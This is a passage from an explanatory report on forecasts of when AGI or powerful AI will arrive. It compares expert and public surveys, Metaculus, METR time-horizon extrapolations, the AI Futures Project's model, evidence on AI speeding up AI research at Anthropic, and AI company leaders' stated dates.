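The comparison covers only people who took part both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters, so the increase does not come from new members. Superforecasters moved the most. Their most common top choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" by 2026, when they had closed about half the gap with the experts. Because superforecasters have a record of updating well and no career in AI to defend, their shift is some evidence that nine months of AI news pointed towards larger effects. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

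Experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at level 9 or 10, meaning at least as important as agriculture. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second is a product of medians, so the method may explain some of the difference. But the answers suggest that many experts think AI could transform society before it outperforms good professionals in every office job, or at least before a majority of the panel agrees that it has.

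In LEAP, expecting AI to have a large effect goes together with expecting that effect to be good. Over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. But two-thirds of experts and two-thirds of the public expect people to become worse at forming personal relationships.

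### Staff at an AI company and the American public

LEAP's experts come from many kinds of employer. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making such a discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. Respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would use AI for the task. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by 박정환, gives the details. The polling firm Morning Consult collected 10,980 responses from an online panel that people join by choice and weighted them to the adult population. It asked half the respondents about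 2027 and half about 2030, so the 39% comes from roughly half the sample. The staff figures come from an unweighted internal poll of 1,334 people across all departments.

US adults could answer "don't know", while Anthropic's staff could only skip a question, which affects the comparison. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of US adults answered "don't know", and the analysis leaves them out. If the Nobel question was within that range, about 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said yes. The 39% also measures only how many people said yes, not how likely they thought it was. The figure could be the same if four in ten were certain and the rest thought it impossible, or if almost everyone were close to undecided.

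Even so, a gap of 52 percentage points is far too large for these details to explain. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but differed on what it will be able to do in four years, including in their own jobs. Employed US adults expected, on average, that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 28% of their working time, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

Sacher and colleagues attribute much of this to experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Someone who has seen a day's work shrink to two hours may find further gains easy to imagine. Staff also see how quickly one model replaces another. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, so a single survey can't show how much working there changed employees' expectations.

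In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers then entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median US adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Neither group forecast these numbers directly, and they depend on the model. Even the public's figure is about twice the usual American growth rate.

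Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 US adults between 17 and 24 September. The implied growth rate hardly changed, at 5.6%, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. A five-point rise in a month is large for a question about 2030, and it suggests that many people don't have firm views on it.

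### What national polls ask

National polls more often ask about AI's pace or its place in daily life than about AGI. The nearest thing to a question about timing is in Elon University's nationwide survey of US adults, held from 14 to 18 May 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 18% think AI already heavily influences their daily routine, 45% expect it to within five years, and 16% say it will never significantly affect them.

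So 63% of Americans expect AI to influence them heavily by about 2031 or feel that it already does. This doesn't show that they expect AGI by then, because a chatbot that plans meals and writes emails could heavily influence someone's routine without matching a professional at anything. In the same survey, 65% had used a large language model in the past week, and many of them may have been thinking of more use of this kind.

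An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). This is also weak evidence of when they expect AGI, because people can object to the current pace or welcome it whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2070. Whether company messages change these opinions is a separate question.

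### Metaculus

The most quoted running forecast of AGI comes from a website where anyone can take part. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* stood at 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters. Its definition has little in common with LEAP's. Manifold, a prediction market that runs a copy of the question under the same rules, lists four conditions that a single system must satisfy:

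- **Conversation.** It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine.
- **Robotics.** Given suitable hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- **Knowledge.** It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects, with no subject below 75%.
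- **Programming.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding benchmark called APPS on its first attempt.

A single unified system has to meet all four conditions, so four specialised programs joined together would not count. The system must be able, for instance, to report on its progress while building the car. The question resolves on the first of three events: a demonstration that meets all four conditions, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can meet them, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. When OpenAI talked of an "AGI era", it made no statement about these conditions, and the question was still open three months later.

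*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that advises people on working on AI risks, argues that the definition is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict for anyone interested in office work or research, because robotics lags behind and could delay the date by itself. It is too lenient because it does not test whether a system can carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea, so a model could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

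The forecast has moved a long way, and not always in the same direction.

| When | Median forecast | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | About 5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | Just over 3 years |

Matthew Barnett opened the question in August 2020. The 2020 entry comes from 80,000 Hours, and the others come from copies of the question page, including one saved by the Longterm Wiki in March 2026. During 2025 the median moved more than three years later, and over the following fourteen months it moved all the way back. It was April 2030 in both early 2025 and December 2026, so anyone who looked only at those two times might have concluded that opinion had been stable.

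The early 2025 forecast also had a wide spread, with a 25% chance of a date by October 2026 and a 25% chance of one after April 2038, according to Metaculus. Its forecasters see other groups' work. The page's users list developments they think bear on the answer, and in December 2026 the list included a new timelines update from the AI Futures Project. Agreement between Metaculus and that group is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that hadn't read each other's work.

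The gap between Metaculus's 2030 and LEAP's roughly 2057 reflects who answers as well as how AGI is defined. 80,000 Hours compares several groups that used the Metaculus definition, including two that had proved themselves on short-range questions. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters in a forecasting tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an exceptional record and a much closer interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

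Many people came to expect AGI sooner during the year between the two forecasts, which explains part of the difference. The rest could be due to knowledge or selection bias. The 2022 group knew less about AI, and its forecasts of growth in training computation soon proved wrong, which counts in favour of Samotsvety. But Samotsvety's members, like many Metaculus users, follow AI closely partly because they already think it important. Forecasting skill doesn't remove that bias, and any group that knows the field well will include people who chose to study it.

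## How trends in AI ability are turned into a date

Unlike survey respondents, forecasters who extrapolate a trend have to state their assumptions, so readers can change any one of them and see how far the date moves. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, which at first relied mainly on METR's measurements of time horizons.

### What METR measures

METR has a collection of software tasks, and it pays skilled people to do them so that it knows how long each one takes. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks. Agents nearly always manage the short ones and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results:

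P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the value of t that gives 0.8. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

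The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long tasks take humans. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in ten minutes, and the figure does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for three hours.

The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives several reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026): the suite contains few very long tasks, METR has often had to guess how long those take people, and the best models can already do nearly all the tasks in the suite. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, rising from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than 14 months.

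*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the trend more than the latest point. That is sensible for judging whether progress continues, but estimating a date also requires the latest point.

### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

months needed = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

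The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. In May 2026 the record horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours. Suppose that an AI needs a horizon of one work-year, about 2,000 hours, before it can replace a company's programmers. That is 645 times the record, or 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the AI would reach that horizon in about 37 months, in June 2029. If it needs a horizon of three work-years and each doubling takes 5.5 months, it would take about 60 months, until May 2031.

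The table gives the wait in months under these and some other assumptions. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required horizon | 4-month doublings | 5.5-month doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 37 | 51 | 25 |
| 3 work-years | 44 | 60 | 27 |
| 100 work-years | 64 | 88 | 33 |

Within the range of values that the AI Futures Project has used, the doubling time affects the date most. Lengthening it from 4 months to 5.5 adds 14 to 16 months, while tripling the requirement from one work-year to three adds six to nine. If the present horizon is half of METR's estimate, the date slips by one doubling time. If the requirement could be a hundred work-years, the date is much more uncertain, but only when doublings stay the same length. If they get shorter, even that requirement adds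 just eight months.

### Why doublings might get shorter

If the first doubling of the horizon takes d months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take d × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r) months. For d = 4 and r = 0.9, any number of doublings takes less than 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite at 40 months.

Long projects consist largely of shorter steps, so an agent that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them may find a two-year project little harder than a one-year project. An AI that could do anything a skilled person can do, given time, would have no finite horizon. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than a steady exponential, though nobody knows whether that stage has begun.

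Another reason is that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. The record so far is consistent with some acceleration, whatever the cause. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and they have doubled faster since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of ability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures, including METR's horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration seemed to come from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A new kind of model could raise the growth rate once without making each doubling shorter than the last.

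### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's simulation tracks effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. If better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the company's effective compute has tripled.

As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding in an AI company. Researchers can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner, which raises effective compute further. In the next stage, AI also acquires research taste and begins to choose the experiments. Several things slow this loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments themselves need compute, and a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a new algorithm. The team added the training delay in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

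To produce a date, the simulation needs an estimate of how much effective compute corresponds to the Automated Coder, the team's milestone for full coding automation. The original version derived this estimate from the time horizon required for that milestone, which no one knows. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Their favourite is coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes a company's software engineers faster. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

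months needed = doubling time × log2((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These inputs give log2(19), or 4.2, doublings, which take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028.

This largely answers the objection that nobody knows what horizon would be enough. The full simulation's median case requires a speed-up of 32 rather than 20, which delays the date by less than four months. But the new method moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the trend to the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. In an April 2026 survey,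 Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the wait is 44 months if the present speed-up is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the staff survey's question was and how long people spent on it. Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but reply that a constant bias would distort its level more than its growth: the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and the excess over 1 would still have doubled more than three times. But the bias could have grown as enthusiasm for coding agents spread.

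The other alternative is to use revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The team extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reaches the Automated Coder. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability because it also depends on prices, profit margins and the share of chips that serve customers. Industry-wide growth can also mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) points out that total revenue at frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, had become a larger share of the total.

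With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This is a weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledges it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

### How the dates moved between 2025 and August 2026

The project became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The title gives the year the authors thought most likely, though many readers took it as their median. Their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates.

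Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication it was 2028, and other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team kept 2027 partly because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

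The later revisions concern the Automated Coder.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Better modelling of AI-assisted research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster horizon growth, lower required horizon |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and revenue added |

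Partly automated research sped up progress less in the December simulation than in its predecessor. By April, there was new evidence about AI itself. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued that trend. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three work-years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

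Those are the two cases worked out above, which gave 60 months and 37 months. The faster doubling accounts for 16 months of the 23-month difference, and the lower requirement accounts for the other seven. The trend was measured, though noisily, while the lower requirement was a judgement about how good a model felt to use. The simple formula still gives a later date than Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, because the simulation allows doubling times to get shorter.

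The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier than the simulation's because real progress had been running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Lifland moved his later than the simulation's to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent dates were January 2027 and April 2030. Both work from the same simulation, so the forty-year gap between their later dates reflects their personal judgement.

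### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these forecasts depended on guesses about how much AI was already speeding up AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside estimate of this speedup at a leading company.

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

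The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

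METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

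Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark figures alone would support a more cautious conclusion, and the case for the 80% share depends heavily on trusting METR.

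If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both training computation and better software. If training computation used to supply between a third and a half of progress and is growing no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it did for the overall rate of progress to double.

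Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes a standard economic formula in which the two count equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment computation)

If experiments are held constant, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 for software, which requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. That is close enough to her estimate to be encouraging, but staff reports have the weaknesses already described, and the squaring rule comes from an assumed formula.

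### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind had looked for the same effect in its own work. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon*, published in October 2026, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

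Anthropic could be further ahead in automating research, or Google's much larger organisation could be slower to benefit. The evidence also differs, because Google assessed itself, while outsiders assessed Anthropic but could publish only part of what they saw. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together is compatible with a large effect at one company and little effect at another.

Then on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, although this one sounds like a reversal. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The interview also gives no growth rate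 to compare with the October index.

### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the forecast has changed more since August than the years alone suggest. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

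METR's report was the largest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a gain equal to about 80% of the 90% increase METR measured. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

They then estimated the new date in several ways. If progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Anthropic has published the share of its research tasks at various levels of automation, and extending those figures gives late 2027.

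For the earliest date, the team ran its simulation with many settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. It moved later when the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. This filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it keeps runs that the team had recently considered very unlikely. A surprise of this size may mean that the simulation has the wrong structure, which choosing different settings won't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

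The straight-line result is better support for 2027 because it doesn't assume that the feedback will strengthen, though it does assume that Anthropic's pace over one year is real and will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the same evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### What critics dispute

METR tests AI on software tasks with results that it can score. Most jobs also involve vague goals, other people and knowledge that no one has written down, so success at METR's tasks may be weak evidence that AI can do those jobs. The modellers reply that their early milestones concern only work inside an AI company. Once AI can do that work, they expect it to develop the remaining abilities quickly.

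Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this last step is what people with later dates doubt. They question whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to an AI that outperforms experts everywhere. Automated researchers might still lack data from fields such as law or management, and collecting it could take years however fast they run. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, so its findings don't bear on this step. The objection therefore weakens the forecast for AI that outperforms experts everywhere more than the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

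The evidence for acceleration also depends on few observations. In the spring of 2026, a sceptic could reasonably treat one model, Anthropic's Mythos, as a one-off jump above an unchanged trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included. The extra models make a one-off jump less likely, but they all come from one company and cover about a year. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 also shows how much the result still depends on the analyst.

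Tadepalli also proposes that the cause could be computation used for experiments, since METR ruled out faster growth only in computation used for training. In Cotra's formula, quadrupling experiment computation doubles research output with no extra labour. If Anthropic's experiment computation has grown unusually fast, part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI came from buying more chips, and that part will last only while Anthropic keeps buying more.

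Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize and a former Epoch AI researcher, used a similar argument to reach a much later date. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, he gave a median of about 2045 for the full automation of remote work. He thought AI still lacked several abilities that jobs require, such as pursuing a goal coherently over long periods. Each major new ability of the previous decade had come with an enormous increase in computation, and he did not expect computation to keep growing that fast much beyond 2030. He also pointed out that AI's revenue was tiny compared with what the world pays for labour. Revenue growth has since sped up, which weakens that part of his argument.

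Erdil disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. In Cotra's formula it can, though a hundred times the labour with the same computation yields only ten times the research. If Erdil is right that ideas are worth little until someone has tested them at scale, the extra researchers could add almost nothing.

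## What AI company leaders predict, and how far to trust them

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates for AGI. Some readers treat these dates as inside information, and others dismiss them as marketing.

### The dates and how they have moved

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecasts "powerful AI" rather than AGI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though possibly much further off. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said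 this depended on exponential progress continuing, "which is not certain". In February 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that powerful AI was one to three years away and nearly certain by 2035, according to a summary of Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). His estimate of the time remaining was thus about the same as a year earlier.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has given dates for several different milestones. In September 2025 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Asked on a livestream a month later when AGI would happen, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead offered a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports. In February 2026 he said that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them (Fortune,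 2026). That is partly a claim about quantity, since enough copies of a moderately able model might satisfy it. He has since written that AI will do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, according to gentic.news, which relied on a social media post about his essay. If that account is right, he kept the March 2028 date but made the goal easier to meet.

Demis Hassabis has moved his AGI forecast earlier, and Kanchwala quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029. His colleague Shane Legg long gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. On 25 November 2026, Legg raised this to a provisional 65% for a date before 2028, according to a Digg report.

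Elon Musk once expected an AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores as a miss. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said such an AI might come by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

| Leader | Milestone | Latest date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI | 2027 to 2029 | Later |
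| Altman | AI that does OpenAI's research | March 2028 | Same date, easier milestone |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Sooner |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Sooner |
| Musk | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | Later |

### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

Anthropic has gone further than its rivals by making a dated prediction as a company. When it announced its recommendations to the White House science office in March 2025, it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined this prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Greenblatt, 2025) and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

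Anthropic had not given a probability, and its wording varied. In the recommendations themselves, it wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But it also wrote that someone would build it "during this Administration", meaning before January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a chance of perhaps 80%. He decided to treat the early-2027 prediction as a 50% forecast.

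He then listed what powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, should be able to do:

- **AI research.** It advances AI with almost no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would.
- **Other science.** In most relevant fields, it can take over nearly all the research that a given company's staff could do remotely.
- **Office work.** It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

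If AI clearly cannot do these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Greenblatt considers AI research the easiest of the three to judge, at least for employees of AI companies.

He also wanted earlier signs, so he worked out what would have to happen first. He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, in which an equivalent system appears in September 2027. In October 2025 the real world was about four months behind that scenario. The scenario had 27 months of events left, but March 2027 was only 17 months away, so he compressed those events to about 60% of their original length.

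| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes an engineer's one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not given | Does virtually all research engineering |
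| February 2027 | Not given | Does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not given | Powerful AI |

### Why Greenblatt said 6%

This schedule requires much faster progress than the trend Greenblatt saw. METR's time horizons were on course to reach 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. He guessed that the horizon was about half as long on an AI company's real engineering tasks, or eight hours. The schedule required AI to do tasks of six working months, or about 1,000 hours, in September. Even in December, the trend would have been seven doublings short of that.

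He expected further delays after that. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires AI to beat the best engineers at their hardest tasks, and AI has often needed more than a year to get from one level to the other. Powerful AI could also come one to four years after AI has fully automated engineering. He did not think partial automation would speed up progress enough for powerful AI to arrive in time, because he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

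Greenblatt had some sympathy with the reply that AI had gone from barely able to do software engineering as an agent to fairly good at it in the eighteen months to late 2025, so another eighteen months might be enough for it to learn the rest. METR's trend was also short, and someone looking for a pattern might have found it by luck. These points made him less certain, but he still thought a trend-breaking advance was needed, and he believed such advances in AI come roughly once a decade.

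### What has happened since

The 6% is now more than a year old, and AI has improved faster than Greenblatt expected. On the trend he relied on, AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but METR reported in May that it could already do slightly longer tasks at that success rate. He had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

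His main mistake was underestimating AI on software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected its time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated about twenty times. The AI can write its own tests and keep revising its work until the work passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Most AI research does not work this way, because experiments are expensive and someone has to judge which are worth running. He found AI's judgement still poor and improving more slowly than its other abilities.

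METR's November report puts AI progress closer to the Anthropic schedule than Greenblatt thought likely. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from the report. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that corresponds to engineers working about ten times as fast, which would be on schedule for late 2026. Lifland and colleagues also put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, while the Anthropic prediction requires a six-month lead.

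The schedule has AI doing virtually all research engineering by December 2026, but METR had found only weeks earlier that the most important parts of model training still depended on people. Even Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, not necessarily in the first half, and powerful AI is a harder milestone. A new estimate would probably be above 6% but well below 50%.

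Anthropic's leaders now give later dates than the company's official prediction. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early-2027 prediction was still the company's view. In *Import AI 455*, published the following May, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and he did not expect this in 2026. Powerful AI should be able to do this, so his estimate is hard to reconcile with even odds of powerful AI by early 2027.

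### The case that leaders talk up AGI

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". It also reports his view that a company makes others depend on it by calling the technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate. On this account, warnings and promises both serve to attract investors and talented staff and to give a company influence over the rules.

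If leaders choose their dates out of self-interest, those who most need outside money should give the earliest ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. Musk and Amodei give early dates and run businesses that need enormous capital, while Hassabis, whose lab can draw on Google's profits, gives a slightly later one. But Legg also works for Google, and he expects AGI sooner than Hassabis does. Altman has as much reason as anyone to promise AGI soon, yet his 2030 date was later than his rivals'. Amodei's dates also moved later while Anthropic was raising money, though investors may not notice the difference between one to two years and one to three.

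Securities filings offer a better test, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in them. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document in which an American company describes its business before first selling shares to the public. In it, the company tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's list of risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

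Risk warnings in IPO statements are weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. A company is more likely to face a lawsuit for leaving out a risk than for including a remote one, so its lawyers have good reason to list unlikely risks too. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes a warning that gives no date and says only that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.

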